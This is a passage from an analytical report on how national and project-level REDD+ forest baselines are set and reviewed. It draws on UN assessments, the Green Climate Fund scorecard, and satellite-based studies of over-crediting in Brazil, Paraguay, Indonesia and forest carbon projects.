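Nigeria's review shows that even a mismatch on a listed criterion need not change the reference level. The country's inventory put forest emissions at five to six times that level. According to the UNFCCC, Nigeria replied that the reference level used better methods, and it agreed to make the two consistent later. The reviewers welcomed the explanation and listed consistency as an area for future improvement.

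The 2019 reviewers had made the same recommendation. The 2026 team also repeated three others from the 2019 review: publishing the calculation spreadsheets, counting soil carbon, and separating plantations from natural forest. Nigeria had followed some of the earlier advice, notably by adding forest degradation to its accounts. Countries do act on recommendations, but they choose which ones to follow and when.

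Nigeria's reference level and the inventory differ by more than 240 Mt a year. This does not prove that the level is too high, since it would be far too low if the inventory were right. But a donor would want to know how much of the gap comes from different definitions of forest and how much from error, which the assessment did not settle.

The reviewers also found that Nigeria's information on fire was inconsistent. Nigeria had blamed wildfires for its shortage of litter samples, but its accounts recorded no forest degradation from fire between 2017 and 2020, while the figures it gave FAO showed about 2 million hectares of forest burning each year. Nigeria answered that it had counted only fires that visibly degraded forest in its sample sites. The reviewers suggested comparing the results with satellite fire maps in future.

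The reviewers also could not fully reconstruct Nigeria's reference level. Nigeria supplied its field measurements but had not grouped the plots by ecological zone, so the reviewers could not reproduce its figures for the carbon in forests before clearing. They called the information "mostly complete" and found it in "overall accordance" with the guidelines.

### Which way levels move

If reviewers mainly removed exaggeration, most levels would fall during an assessment. In seven recent cases, two fell, four rose and one stayed the same:

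| Country | Year | Submitted level (Mt a year) | Level after review (Mt a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2024 | 46.9 | 32.4 |
| Guyana | 2025 | 141.9 | 32.7 for emissions, −68.1 for removals |
| Papua New Guinea | 2023 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Nigeria | 2026 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| Cuba | 2025 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| Timor-Leste | 2023 | −0.216 | −0.197 |
| Honduras | 2023 | −17.3 | −5.5 |

The two reductions were large. UNFCCC records a cut of 31% in Côte d'Ivoire's reference level for emissions, which would reduce payments by up to $73 million a year at $5 a tonne. Most of the increases were small, but the one in Honduras was not. A country has a negative level when its forests absorb more carbon dioxide than they emit, and it must absorb still more to earn credits. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference emission level* for Honduras shows a change that made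 the country's level 11.8 Mt a year easier to beat. Timor-Leste's level became easier to beat by only about 19,000 tonnes, according to UNFCCC.

These differences do not translate directly into money. When reviewers correct a method, the country should also use the corrected method for its later emissions, and much of the change may then cancel out. Cuba's two numbers are not comparable. Its original submission covered only the east and part of the centre of the country, while the revised one covers the whole country, adds deforestation and uses a reference period one year shorter, according to UNFCCC's report of the same name.

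Seven cases chosen without any sampling method cannot show how often levels rise or fall in general, but they do show that assessment does not always lower high levels. Papua New Guinea is also a second example of reviewers leaving an upward adjustment in place. The country had raised its level because it has extensive forest and little deforestation, and UNFCCC reports that it revised its submission without changing the figure.

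### The Green Climate Fund's scorecard

A payer can reject a reference level that has passed through the UN process. The Green Climate Fund uses a scorecard to decide. In its pilot programme, a country had to pass every criterion, and the fund then multiplied the tonnes on offer by the country's score divided by the maximum of 48 points. The fund's *Special Study on REDD+ results based-payment projects* (2024) reports that eight countries received $496.7 million in this way.

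The Green Climate Fund's *Policy for results-based payments for REDD+* keeps the same design for new proposals, with a maximum of 44 points:

tonnes paid for = 90% of tonnes offered × (score ÷ 44)

The 10% deduction covers the risk that emissions rise again later. If a country offers 10 Mt and scores 33 points, the fund pays for 6.75 Mt, or $54 million at its current price of $8 a tonne. The fund adds 3.5% if the country will spend the money in ways that bring further benefits, for example to biodiversity.

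The fund is much stricter than the UN reviewers about upward adjustments. It accepts them only from countries with more than 50% forest cover and deforestation below 0.22% a year. The adjustment can be no more than 0.05% of the carbon stock, half the percentage in the pilot, and no more than 10% of the reference level. Guyana's adjustment makes up 66% of its level, so its current level would fail. Under the 10% limit, Guyana could justify a level of at most about 12.3 Mt. With emissions of 11.0 Mt a year, it could then claim about 1.2 Mt a year instead of 21.7 Mt.

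The fund scores most of the other criteria from the UN's technical assessment report, which applicants must link to in their proposals, as PNG REDD+ did. The fund's advisory panel also recruits forest experts from the UN roster. If the UN reviewers missed a problem, the fund may well miss it too.

It also penalises errors rather arbitrarily. The fund can reject a country over a serious unresolved accuracy problem, but if the country lacked the data to fix it and the fund considers it immaterial, the country loses one point, or 2.3% of the maximum payment. The penalty does not depend on how many tonnes are in doubt. A country that earned the lowest passing mark on every criterion would still score 17 points and receive 39% of the maximum.

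Nigeria might lose no marks for the mismatch with its inventory. The fund gives full marks when an inconsistency arises because the reference level uses better data and methods, which is the explanation Nigeria gave the UN reviewers. The fund normally rejects a level that is higher than the country's previous one for the same activities and carbon pools, but it makes an exception for improvements in data or methods. Its staff would have to judge whether better measurement explains Nigeria's increase.

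Colombia's case suggests that a proposal can pass the scorecard while important doubts remain. In August 2020, the Green Climate Fund's board approved $28.2 million for the country's results in 2015 and 2016. Lang (2020), in *The Green Climate Fund Board discussion about Colombia’s REDD+ funding proposal*, writes that any reductions had already reversed by then and that the board discussion included reservations about the scorecard. Lang publishes REDD-Monitor, a website critical of REDD+.

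The current policy deals with part of this problem by reducing what a country can gain from selling results only from its good years. If a country offers results from only some years of a results period and its emissions exceed the reference level in the remaining years, the fund subtracts the excess. If the results for those remaining years are not ready, the fund holds back 12% of the tonnes until they are.

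### Third-party validation

Carbon markets use professional auditors. Before ART issues credits under its TREES standard, an accredited outside firm must check the country's reference level and reported emissions. Checking the reference level and the programme's design is called validation, and checking the results is called verification. Unlike UN reviewers, the auditor can withhold approval until the country corrects an error, and without approval the country gets no credits.

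Two features limit the protection this gives buyers. The country hires and pays the auditor, so the firm has some reason to keep its client happy, although it could lose its accreditation for careless work. The auditor also checks against the standard, so if the standard calls for a five-year average, a correctly calculated one passes even if everyone expects emissions to fall. A reference level correctly calculated with ART's method for heavily forested countries passes in the same way. Only ART can change the rules of that method, and the ICVCM has asked it to do so.

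### The case for a facilitative review

Giving the UN review the power to reject levels would have demanded much more of governments. Forest policy affects farming, mining, roads and land rights, and many governments would resist letting two foreign experts decide whether their plans were believable. They took the same position on a related review of countries' climate reports, which UNFCCC's *Decision 20/CP.19* (2013) describes as "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty".

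Submission is also voluntary, so a government that expects a public rejection can choose not to submit, and outsiders then learn nothing about its data. WWF, the conservation organisation, reports that participants in the process found exchanges with reviewers productive when countries were fully open about data, methods and assumptions. Nigeria gave its reviewers the raw data for all 7,419 sample sites and a copy of an unpublished study, which they used to find mistakes. A government might share less if any mistake could lead to the rejection of its whole submission.

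Some errors also come from a lack of money. Nigeria collected its data on forest change with help from a Canadian aid programme, and said that the programme's time limits and scope prevented it from adding sample sites where degradation was likely. Rejecting Nigeria's level would not have paid for those sites. Demanding entry requirements can also favour experienced countries when money goes to whoever is ready first. In the Green Climate Fund's pilot, seven of the eight successful countries were in Latin America, where governments had more than ten years of experience with REDD+ projects.

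These are good arguments for a gentle review of measurements, which countries can improve with practice and advice, but weaker ones for a gentle review of forecasts. Guyana can learn to measure soil carbon better, but it cannot learn through practice how much forest it would have lost without payments. Capacity building also gives a donor no reason to pay for 21.7 Mt a year because the figure has been explained more fully.

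A sensible division of labour would have UN reviewers check the data and payers judge the forecast. The Green Climate Fund partly judges the forecast through its limits on adjustments. But the UN process has no later stage for reconsidering it. When experts reviewed Guyana's reported results in 2024, the comparison used the 46.3 Mt level assessed in 2015, according to the UNFCCC.

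## Evidence that national reference levels have been too high

A payer can't judge a reference level just by comparing it with later emissions, because a gap between them may reflect successful policy. Showing that the level was inflated requires evidence about what emissions would have been without the policy, or about how the country set the level.

A reference level can be too high in three ways. An outdated level records past emissions correctly, but clearing had already slowed by the time crediting began. Yearly data up to that point are usually enough to show this. A mismeasured level overstates emissions during the reference period, which a second measurement of the same years can reveal. A level is chosen for gain if the government picked the years, definitions or method because they would bring in more money. Showing that requires evidence of what officials knew and which alternatives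 they rejected, or a pattern across many countries in which doubtful choices nearly always bring the country more money.

A reference level can have more than one of these faults, since a government can pick an outdated average on purpose, but each fault needs a different remedy. Using more recent years corrects an outdated level, and better maps correct a mismeasured one. A government that picks levels for gain will keep doing so until someone else sets them.

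### Brazil's average for 1996 to 2010

Brazil was the first country to submit a reference level to the UN for results-based payments and the first that the Green Climate Fund agreed to pay under its pilot programme. Its levels cover deforestation in the Amazon biome, which makes up about half of the country's territory. Level A, which applied to results from 2006 to 2010, is the 1996–2005 average of 1,106 Mt a year. Level B, which applied to results from 2011 to 2015, is the 1996–2010 average of 908 Mt a year.

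UNDP's *REDD+ results-based payments for results achieved by Brazil in the Amazon biome* (2018), the UN agency's funding proposal for Brazil, reports total reductions of 1,255 Mt for 2014 and 2015. The pilot limited each country to 30 Mt, and Brazil offered 2% of its total, or 25.1 Mt. In February 2019 the fund's board approved payment for 18.8 Mt, which implies that Brazil scored 36 of the 48 points on the scorecard. With a 2.5% bonus for benefits beyond carbon, the payment was $96.5 million.

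The reported reductions imply emissions of 274 Mt in 2014 and 288 Mt in 2015, so emissions could have tripled without reaching the reference level. The rate of clearing was higher by the time of the payment, but Jutta Kill of the World Rainforest Movement, a campaign group, said that deforestation could double even from that rate and Brazil would still qualify (Sax, 2019, *Fears of a dire precedent as Brazil seeks results-based REDD+ payment*).

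The critics' arithmetic is correct. At the proposal's average of 151.6 tonnes of carbon per hectare, 908 Mt of CO2 corresponds to clearing about 16,300 square kilometres a year. Brazil's official monitoring recorded almost 8,000 square kilometres of clearing in 2018.

Brazil's own figures also show how much depended on the years it averaged:

| Years averaged | Reference level (Mt a year) | Reduction for 2014–2015 (Mt in total) |
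|---|---|---|
| 1996–2005 (level A) | 1,106 | 1,651 |
| 1996–2010 (level B, used for the payment) | 908 | 1,255 |
| 2006–2010 | 512 | 462 |
| 2006–2013 | 423 | 285 |
| 2011–2013 | 275 | none |

Level B was outdated. Ten of the fifteen years in its reference period were before the large fall in clearing, and the period ended three years before the results that the fund paid for. In the three years between, emissions were never more than about a third of the level.

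There is much less reason to think that Brazil mismeasured its emissions. According to UNDP, the average emissions used to set the reference level differ, for 1996–2002, by only 0.17% from the average in the national greenhouse gas inventory for 1994–2002. The same institutions produced both estimates from the same carbon map, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the satellite data are public, and outside scientists regard them as reliable.

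The high level probably made little difference to the $96.5 million payment. Any level above about 293 Mt a year would have given Brazil the 25 Mt it offered. Of the alternatives in the table, only the 2011–2013 average would have ruled out the payment. The level mattered much more for the total Brazil could claim, which would have been worth $6.3 billion at $5 a tonne, and for the precedent it set for other countries.

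### Whether the fall in clearing deserved a reward

Daniel Nepstad, who heads the Earth Innovation Institute and has studied deforestation in Brazil for 30 years, defended the level as appropriate and scientifically rigorous. He told Sax that the gap between the level and current deforestation measured Brazil's success, and that critics would punish the country for reducing deforestation so quickly up to 2012.

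This is a reasonable argument about what Brazil deserved for acting early, before 2012, but it doesn't show that emissions in 2014 would have returned to 908 Mt without further effort.

Later clearing suggests that neither 908 Mt nor the 275 Mt average for 2011–2013 was a good estimate of business as usual. Clearing rose again after 2012, so emissions were not certain to stay low. But the almost 8,000 square kilometres cleared in 2018 represent only about 445 Mt, roughly half of level B. This comparison is approximate because the official clearing figure covers a larger region than the reference level, and some forest policies were still in force in 2018.

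Critics also objected that the fund was paying for years in which deforestation was rising, a central complaint of World Rainforest Movement. The official clearing rate did rise by almost 25% between 2014 and 2015, but the accounts used for the payment, which cover only the Amazon biome and adjust the yearly figures, show an increase of 5%. This objection is weaker than the one about the reference level, because emissions can rise and still be below business as usual.

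The Green Climate Fund's *REDD-PLUS results-based payments for results achieved by Brazil in the Amazon biome* describes the results as fully compliant with UN requirements and the pilot's own rules. An outdated reference level can still comply, because neither set of rules required an average of recent years.

The board also had reasons to approve the payment that were unrelated to emissions. It had been criticized for approving no projects at its meeting the previous July. Brazil's new president, Jair Bolsonaro, had threatened to leave the Paris climate agreement, and Peter May, a professor in Rio de Janeiro, thought a refusal might give him more of an excuse to do so.

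### Brazil's next level

In 2018 Brazil submitted level C, for results from 2016 to 2020. The pattern of the first two levels suggests that level C simply extends the average to 2015, which would make it about 750 Mt a year based on Brazil's reported figures.

Brazil's provisional reduction for 2016 was 362 Mt against the new reference level, compared with 620 Mt for 2015 against the old one. If the new level is taken as the estimated 750 Mt, about 158 Mt of that difference comes from the lower level and about 100 Mt from higher emissions.

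The update therefore corrected the reference level downward, but slowly, because the average still started in 1996 and half of its twenty years came from the period of heavy clearing. An average for 2011–2015 alone would have been 277 Mt, and Brazil would have had no reduction to report for 2016.

### Paraguay's level and one wet year

In November 2019, twelve Paraguayan and international campaign groups asked the Green Climate Fund's board to reject a payment to Paraguay. Lang (2019) published their letter on REDD-Monitor as *Open letter to the Green Climate Fund opposing REDD results-based payments*. The fund still paid $50 million for 9.76 Mt of emission reductions from 2015 to 2017.

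The groups argued that Paraguay's level was inflated because it assumed clearing of 330,000 hectares a year, while statistics from the country's own environment ministry gave 286,000. Clearing fell to about 214,000 hectares in 2015–2016, so using the ministry's figure would have cut that year's credited area from 116,000 hectares to 72,000.

But the letter also lists these clearing rates, which the groups took from Paraguay's funding proposal:

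| Period | Clearing (hectares a year) |
|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 281,746 |
| 2006–2011 | 351,397 |
| 2011–2013 | higher again, no figure given |
| 2013–2014 | 286,626 |
| 2015–2016 | 214,093 |
| By 2017 | 340,928 |

The ministry's 286,000 hectares is close to the rate for a single year, 2013–2014. If clearing in 2011–2013 was at least as high as in 2006–2011, the annual average for 2000–2014 was about 320,000 hectares or more. So 330,000 looks like a plausible historical average, and the groups may have compared it with one unusually low year. This makes the letter weak evidence that Paraguay mismeasured its past clearing, although the groups also report that the fund's technical panel found flaws in the methods.

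Their other argument is stronger. They attribute the low clearing of 2015–2016 to exceptionally wet weather, which made it hard for landowners to clear forest, and say government policy had nothing to do with it. By 2017 the rate was above the 330,000 hectares assumed in the level. If the groups are right about the weather, the fund paid for a drop in clearing that would have happened anyway, even though the level was about right as a long-run average. That drop would be an example of the random variation that Gamarra and colleagues found across the tropics.

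The groups also pointed out that the government was licensing landowners to clear about 400,000 hectares a year, which they cited as proof that Paraguay had no intention of stopping deforestation. The licensing also implies that business-as-usual deforestation might have been above the reference level in a normal year, which makes it harder to call the level inflated. The groups' case is really that Paraguay had done nothing to earn the payment.

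### Indonesia's long reference period

Indonesia received the pilot's largest payment, $103.8 million for results from 2014 to 2017. Its reference level used data from 1990 to 2012, including the late 1990s, when forest loss was high. *Missed carbon emissions from forests* (Nomura, Mitchard and colleagues, 2019) concludes that this long period could let Indonesia claim larger reductions than a shorter one would.

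Indonesia's reference level may also be outdated, but the evidence is thinner than for Brazil. Nomura and colleagues did not calculate how many tonnes the long reference period added. They found that the trend in Indonesia's reported forest area agreed well with satellite data, and saw only some evidence that deforestation had slowed in recent years. They also offered a more favourable explanation for the high rate of loss in Indonesia's submission. The level covers only natural forest, which makes up about half of the country's tree cover and may have been under the greatest threat.

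### What the fund's evaluators found

The Green Climate Fund's independent evaluation unit studied the pilot's seven Latin American projects in 2024. The evaluators reviewed documents and consulted 92 people, mostly from governments, UN agencies and civil society. They did not recalculate any country's reference level, so the study can't show how many of the tonnes paid for were real.

The evaluators concluded that the pilot's terms had helped to reduce risks such as selective use of data, because they defined what the fund would pay for and gave guidelines for reference levels. But the evaluators also acknowledged problems in setting the levels, and cited research by Angelsen and colleagues showing that a country could earn payments while deforestation continued if its level was extrapolated from past rates that were too high. When the fund consulted the public on the pilot's future in 2021,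 participants discussed how long reference periods should be and how closely they should connect to the years of the results, an issue illustrated by Brazil's three-year gap.

The evaluators did not assess whether $5 was the right price for a tonne, but they report that Chile's forest strategy valued carbon benefits at $32.50 a tonne. At that value, a donor paying $5 a tonne would still get benefits worth more than it paid if only one tonne in six was real. This might be a good reason for a public fund to tolerate some over-crediting, though not for a buyer of offsets.

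Some of the tonnes or dollar amounts in the study's payment table may also be wrong. The fund's fixed price and bonus should come to $5.125 per tonne, which matches the figures for Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Paraguay. But the figures for Colombia work out at $4.06 per tonne and those for Argentina at $5.97.

### Submitted data against satellite maps

Nomura and colleagues carried out one of the few independent checks of the data countries submit. They compared the forest areas used in seven Asian and Pacific reference levels with Global Forest Change, a satellite dataset that detects tree loss in the same way everywhere. They matched the satellite data to each country's thresholds for tree cover and minimum area. The comparison covered changes from 2000 to 2010, or from 2006 to 2010 for Cambodia.

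Most of the countries had reported less forest loss than the satellites detected:

| Country | Reported change compared with satellite data | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Reported a gain where satellites showed a loss | Counted only certain production forests |
| Vietnam | Reported a gain where satellites showed a loss | Counted new plantations, including young trees |
| Indonesia | Less loss | Counted only natural forest |
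| Nepal | Less loss | Left out small clearings |
| Papua New Guinea | Less loss | Covered a smaller forest area |
| Cambodia | Less loss up to 2010, but a much steeper fall by 2014 | Used a finer map for 2014 |
| Sri Lanka | More loss | Used low-accuracy maps for only two years |

Only Cambodia and Sri Lanka appeared to have overstated their losses in a way that could lead to over-crediting. Cambodia's average deforestation rate was 2.9% a year with the reference period ending in 2014, but would have been 0.9% if the period had ended in 2010. Part of the increase may come from a change in mapping. Cambodia mapped changes only in patches of at least 25 hectares for 2006 and 2010, but lowered the minimum to 5 hectares for 2014 and so detected more clearing.

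Sri Lanka's maps were 75% accurate overall but only 9% accurate for forest gain. The loss was estimated by comparing just two maps, so errors in either could have a large effect on the estimate.

An important limitation of the study is that the satellites detect the removal of trees, so they record a harvested plantation as forest loss even if the owner replants it. The researchers had no open maps of plantations to correct for this, so some of the loss missing from the national figures, especially in Vietnam and Malaysia, may have been ordinary harvesting.

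Reporting too little loss also doesn't make a reference level safely low, because the losses a country leaves out can grow unnoticed. This could matter a lot in Nepal, where patches smaller than 2.25 hectares accounted for almost half of the loss. Nomura and colleagues found no evidence that countries were shifting their losses into uncounted forms.

More recent cross-country work, including the 2026 studies by Gamarra and colleagues and by Garcia and Sanford, examines the rules for setting reference levels, not the levels countries submitted. The mostly downward trends that Gamarra and colleagues found suggest that outdated averages will be too high more often than too low, but they don't show which countries' levels are inflated. Mertz, Grogan and colleagues (2018) came closer to the test payers need in *Uncertainty in establishing forest reference levels and predicting future forest-based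 carbon stocks*. They built levels for northern Laos from different reference periods and compared them with what later happened to the forest's carbon, but this covers only part of one country.

### Who produced the evidence

Much of the criticism of the pilot comes from campaign groups, and several of the sources make the same argument. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Green Climate Fund and REDD+* (2019) calls Brazil's level inflated because deforestation could more than double and Brazil would still qualify for payment. REDD-Monitor calls the level "artificially high" for the same reason. Two of the critics Sax interviewed work with the World Rainforest Movement and Heinrich Böll Stiftung.

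This hardly matters for Brazil, because anyone can check the argument with the government's figures. It matters more for Paraguay, because nobody independent appears to have tested the groups' explanation that wet weather caused the fall, and their claim about the ministry's statistics looks doubtful.

Independent measurements cover little of what the fund paid for. Of the eight countries it paid, Nomura and colleagues examined only Indonesia, which received 21% of the money. The evidence is also much weaker for whole countries than for individual forest projects. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* reports that 44 such projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as independent estimates support.

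### How large the excess was, and whether governments intended it

The size of the problem in tonnes depends mostly on Brazil. By the end of 2020, 14 countries had reported reductions of 8.94 billion tonnes to the UN, and Brazil accounted for 77% of that. If Brazil had measured its results for 2011–2015 against its average for the preceding five years, it would have reported 1.98 billion tonnes less, a cut of 22% in the 14 countries' total.

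This figure measures how sensitive the total is to the choice of years. It would equal the amount of over-crediting only if emissions would have stayed at their 2006–2010 average without payment or further policy. For most other countries, there is too little evidence even for a calculation like this one.

According to *On fair, effective and efficient REDD mechanism design*, raising the reference level is the easiest way for a government to exaggerate its efforts, but having a motive to do this doesn't show that any government did.

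The limited evidence on intent mostly points to less deliberate causes. Nomura and colleagues found that countries had chosen their reference periods mainly according to what data were available and how good they were. Keiko Nomura, the lead researcher, who had worked for the UN's REDD programme in Myanmar and Sri Lanka, told Mongabay (2019) that the limited data on forests might not be enough. Garcia and Sanford found no systematic evidence that governments had exploited predictable errors in the rules.

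Brazil's choice is harder to judge. When it submitted levels A and B in 2014, it knew that clearing had fallen steeply and that an average starting in 1996 would produce very large reductions. But it had already used 1996 as the starting year for the Amazon Fund, long before the Green Climate Fund announced its pilot in 2017. The published figures don't show whether Brazil kept the method because it was familiar, because it was profitable, or for both reasons.

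Researchers have proposed taking the choice of reference level away from governments, which would make their motives matter less. The article on mechanism design recommends an international centre that would calculate every country's level from consistent data and methods. Nomura and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which an independent party publishes a level for each country and the government has to justify any large difference from it.

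## Baselines calculated afterwards from comparison areas

Even an independent body that set every country's reference level would have to forecast business as usual. A scheme can avoid the forecast by setting its baseline after the crediting period ends. The baseline is then the clearing that took place in forests that resembled the forest in the scheme at the start but were not in a scheme themselves. If crop prices collapse or a drought spreads fires, clearing changes in both places, so much of the effect cancels out.

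Researchers have used this approach mainly to check individual forest projects, whose developers forecast their own baselines and sell the resulting credits. A project is small enough that plenty of similar forest usually lies outside it.

### Matching

Matching pairs pieces of the paid forest with similar pieces of unpaid forest. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Tom Swinfield and colleagues describe a version that compares points on satellite maps:

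1. Sample points across the project. For each one, record the elevation, the slope, the travel time to the nearest health centre (a stand-in for access to markets), and the state of the surrounding forest when the project began and five and ten years earlier.
2. Record the same facts for points elsewhere in the same country and type of ecosystem, leaving out land within 5 km of any REDD+ project.
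3. Pair each project point with the unpaid point that resembles it most.
4. Check that the two groups are alike on average, and discard the sample if they are not.
5. Measure how much forest each group lost after the project began. The difference is the estimated effect of the project.

### Synthetic control

Synthetic control compares the project with a weighted average of several areas. The researcher chooses the weights so that the average reproduces clearing in the project area before the project began. In this invented example, all the areas are the same size and the project starts after year 3:

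| Clearing (hectares a year) | Weight | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average, years 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 60% | 80 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Area B | 40% | 130 | 150 | 215 | 120 |
| Area C | 0% | 300 | 310 | 290 | 310 |
| Weighted average | | 100 | 120 | 140 | 90 |
| Project | | 100 | 120 | 140 | 75 |

For year 3, the weighted average is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 215 = 140 hectares, the same as in the project area. With the same weights, the average for years 4 to 6 is 90 hectares a year. Clearing in the project area averaged 75 hectares a year, so the project avoided an estimated 15 hectares of clearing a year. A developer who had extended the project area's rising trend would have forecast an average of 180 hectares and claimed to have avoided 105, seven times as much.

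A close fit before the project can be a coincidence, so researchers test it. In a validation test, they choose the weights using only the earlier years and check whether the average still follows the project area in the last years before the project starts. In a placebo test, they apply the method to places with no project, where the true effect is zero. If the method often estimates an effect of 15 hectares in such places, the same estimate is poor evidence that a project worked.

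Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025) ran a placebo test of matching in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, using 27 areas of tropical forest and pretending that each had started a project in 2011. Matching done afterwards accounted for 85% of the variation in clearing rates over the following decade. Three forecasts that used only data up to 2011 accounted for 13%, 50% and 51%. The best forecast used the same matching rules but took its clearing rates from the previous decade, so the drop from 85% to 51% mostly reflects changes in conditions that no one could observe in 2011.

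### How far project claims exceeded the estimates

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) applied synthetic control to 27 projects in six countries. Only six of the 26 sites with usable comparisons showed some evidence of reduced clearing. For the 18 projects that had published enough data to calculate credits, the developers' forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. The comparison areas supported 5.5 million of these, or about 6%.

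*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used synthetic control, to study 52 projects. According to iDiv, a German research centre where one of the researchers works, 19% of the projects met their reported targets. About 35% had baselines far higher than the data supported, and most of the Colombian projects claimed a deforestation risk more than ten times the researchers' estimate. Across 48 projects with public credit data, about 35 million credits probably represented real reductions, or 13.2% of tradable credits according to iDiv. Companies and individuals had already used 127 million credits to offset their emissions.

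The 2026 study by Swinfield and colleagues combines six sets of estimates, including those of West and Tang, so it isn't a fully independent check on them. In total, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the estimates support, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.4 to 26.5, and the figure depends heavily on a few large projects. The average project claimed 4.1 times its estimated effect. That average excludes eight projects, included in the total, where clearing was higher than in the comparison areas.

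Clearing was lower than in the comparison areas for 36 of the 44 projects, although the difference was statistically significant for only 12. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, claimed less than the researchers estimated they had achieved. The main fault was in the baselines, which led projects to claim very large reductions when the actual ones were modest.

### The rebuttal

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the 2023 study to be retracted or heavily revised. Their most technical objection concerns the satellite data. If the data detect only some of the clearing and also mistake some standing forest for clearing, then:

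measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For wet tropical forest, the reported detection rate is 83% and the reported false-alarm rate is 0.2%, so the data understate a project's effect by about 17%. For drier parts of Africa, the rates are 19% and 8%, and the data understate the effect by 89%.

They also object to the comparison areas. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects dense rainforest in a logging concession, but three of its four comparison areas are mostly savanna and none is in a concession. Twenty-four of 30 sites failed stricter validation tests. Dropping one filter from the selection of comparison areas reversed the result for seven sites.

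Finally, they found two calculation errors. The study had compared its estimates with the credits that developers forecast instead of the smaller number they later issued, and it had used too low a figure for carbon per hectare. Correcting both raises the supported share from 6.1% to 9.8%.

The criticism of the comparison areas is serious, and it means the results for single projects are unreliable, especially in Africa. But most of the credits as a group are still unsupported. Even with both calculation errors corrected and a further allowance for the 17% understatement in wet forest, only about 12% of the credits are supported. Mitchard and colleagues suggested that matching small pieces of forest might work better than comparing whole areas. Swinfield and colleagues did this for 17 projects and still found that the typical claim was about five times the estimate.

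Developers also object that outsiders miss local threats such as a land dispute or a planned road. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting, compared with accessibility, the strongest factor they could measure. Their 23 projects had together claimed 3.9 times the estimated effect, although five had claimed less than their estimates. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would bring the estimates up to the claims in only five more projects. A factor three times as strong would still leave six with excessive claims.

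The estimates could also be too generous to projects. In the placebo test by Rau and colleagues, matching overestimated how much forest would be cleared without a project by an average of 0.30 percentage points a year. That is slightly more than the average reduction of 0.26 points that Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found in real projects. The two studies used different methods and covered different places, so the bias may not carry over, but if it does, the over-crediting is worse than reported.

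Both sides have interests in the dispute. Mitchard works for a satellite-mapping company, and one of his co-authors sat on an advisory group at Verra, which certified the projects. Several researchers behind the 2026 synthesis help run a charity that promotes after-the-fact methods.

### Why the project baselines were too high

Developers typically measured past clearing in a reference area that they had chosen, then used a model to forecast clearing in the project. Swinfield and colleagues started with their own estimates for 17 projects and substituted the developers' inputs one at a time:

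| Input changed | Avoided clearing (% of forest a year) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent estimate) | 0.18 | |
| Developer's figure for clearing inside the project | 0.20 | +2% |
| Developer's reference area instead of matched forest | 0.64 | +57% |
| Reference-area clearing adjusted to the developer's maps | 0.35 | −37% |
| Developer's forecast | 0.95 | +78% |

This is strong evidence against blaming the satellite data. In a larger group of 36 projects, the public maps showed clearing of 0.26% a year inside the projects, compared with the 0.17% developers had reported. When the researchers counted only long-lasting clearing, the two figures did not differ significantly.

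The reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and started with less forest. At one Peruvian project, the average travel time was 25.5 hours, compared with 13.8 hours in its reference area. Past clearing in such an area is weak evidence of the danger to forest much farther from a town.

The exact percentages are much less certain. Most of the individual steps were not statistically significant, and the 78% for modelling is what the other steps left unexplained. The 57% also combines two effects, because the researchers measured the reference areas in earlier years than the matched forest. Some of it may reflect a slowdown in clearing everywhere.

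Forecasting doesn't always overestimate clearing, since all three forecasting methods in the placebo test underestimated it on average. The researchers applied fixed rules and had no credits to sell, whereas developers could choose among several approved methods. In four of the projects that Swinfield and colleagues examined, one of those methods gave results close to the independent estimates. This suggests that the freedom to choose is a large part of the problem, though it doesn't show that developers meant to exaggerate. West and colleagues list poor foresight, outdated assumptions and deliberate inflation as possible causes.

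### Why whole countries are harder to compare

A researcher can match thousands of points in a project with forest elsewhere in the same country. A national programme has to be compared with other countries, which are few and differ widely. The 71 countries and territories that Gamarra and colleagues studied range from Brazil to small islands.

A country with unusual clearing rates may have no good comparison. A weighted average of other countries' rates, with positive weights that add up to 100%, can never be lower than the lowest of those rates. Guyana clears so little of its forest that almost any combination of other countries would overstate its clearing. Researchers could compare changes in clearing instead of levels, but they would have to assume that Guyana's clearing would have changed in step with clearing elsewhere.

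The comparison countries also need to be unaffected by the scheme, but many are influenced by it. Dozens of countries have submitted reference levels, and some of them adopted new forest policies in the hope of being paid. If those policies reduced deforestation, comparing another country with these countries would understate what it had achieved.

Trade can bias the result in the other direction. Suppose two countries would each emit 100 Mt a year without a scheme. One joins and cuts its emissions to 80 Mt, which raises the price of beef, and ranchers in the other clear enough forest to raise its emissions to 105 Mt. Using the second country as the baseline gives a reduction of 25 Mt, although world emissions fell by only 15 Mt, because the 5 Mt of leakage is added to the first country's 20 Mt cut instead of subtracted from it. The same thing can happen between a project and its comparison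 areas, but a single project is usually too small to move world prices.

Comparing provinces within one country avoids some of these problems but creates another, because national policies reach every province. When Brazil tightened its forest policies after 2004, clearing fell inside and outside the Amazon's forest projects. Subtracting that shared fall is correct when crediting a project, since the developer did not cause it, but when crediting the Brazilian government it would remove the effect of the policies that a donor might want to reward.

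### A provincial programme in Indonesia

*Who gets credit for reduced deforestation?* used a synthetic control and found no significant effect from East Kalimantan's programme. Deforestation had fallen in the province, but it had also fallen across Indonesia, plausibly because of national reforms after 2015.

The researchers then used a second method, which predicts the province's clearing from its own record and the factors driving it, without any comparison areas. This time they found significant reductions in forest loss and degradation in the early years of crediting, but these did not last.

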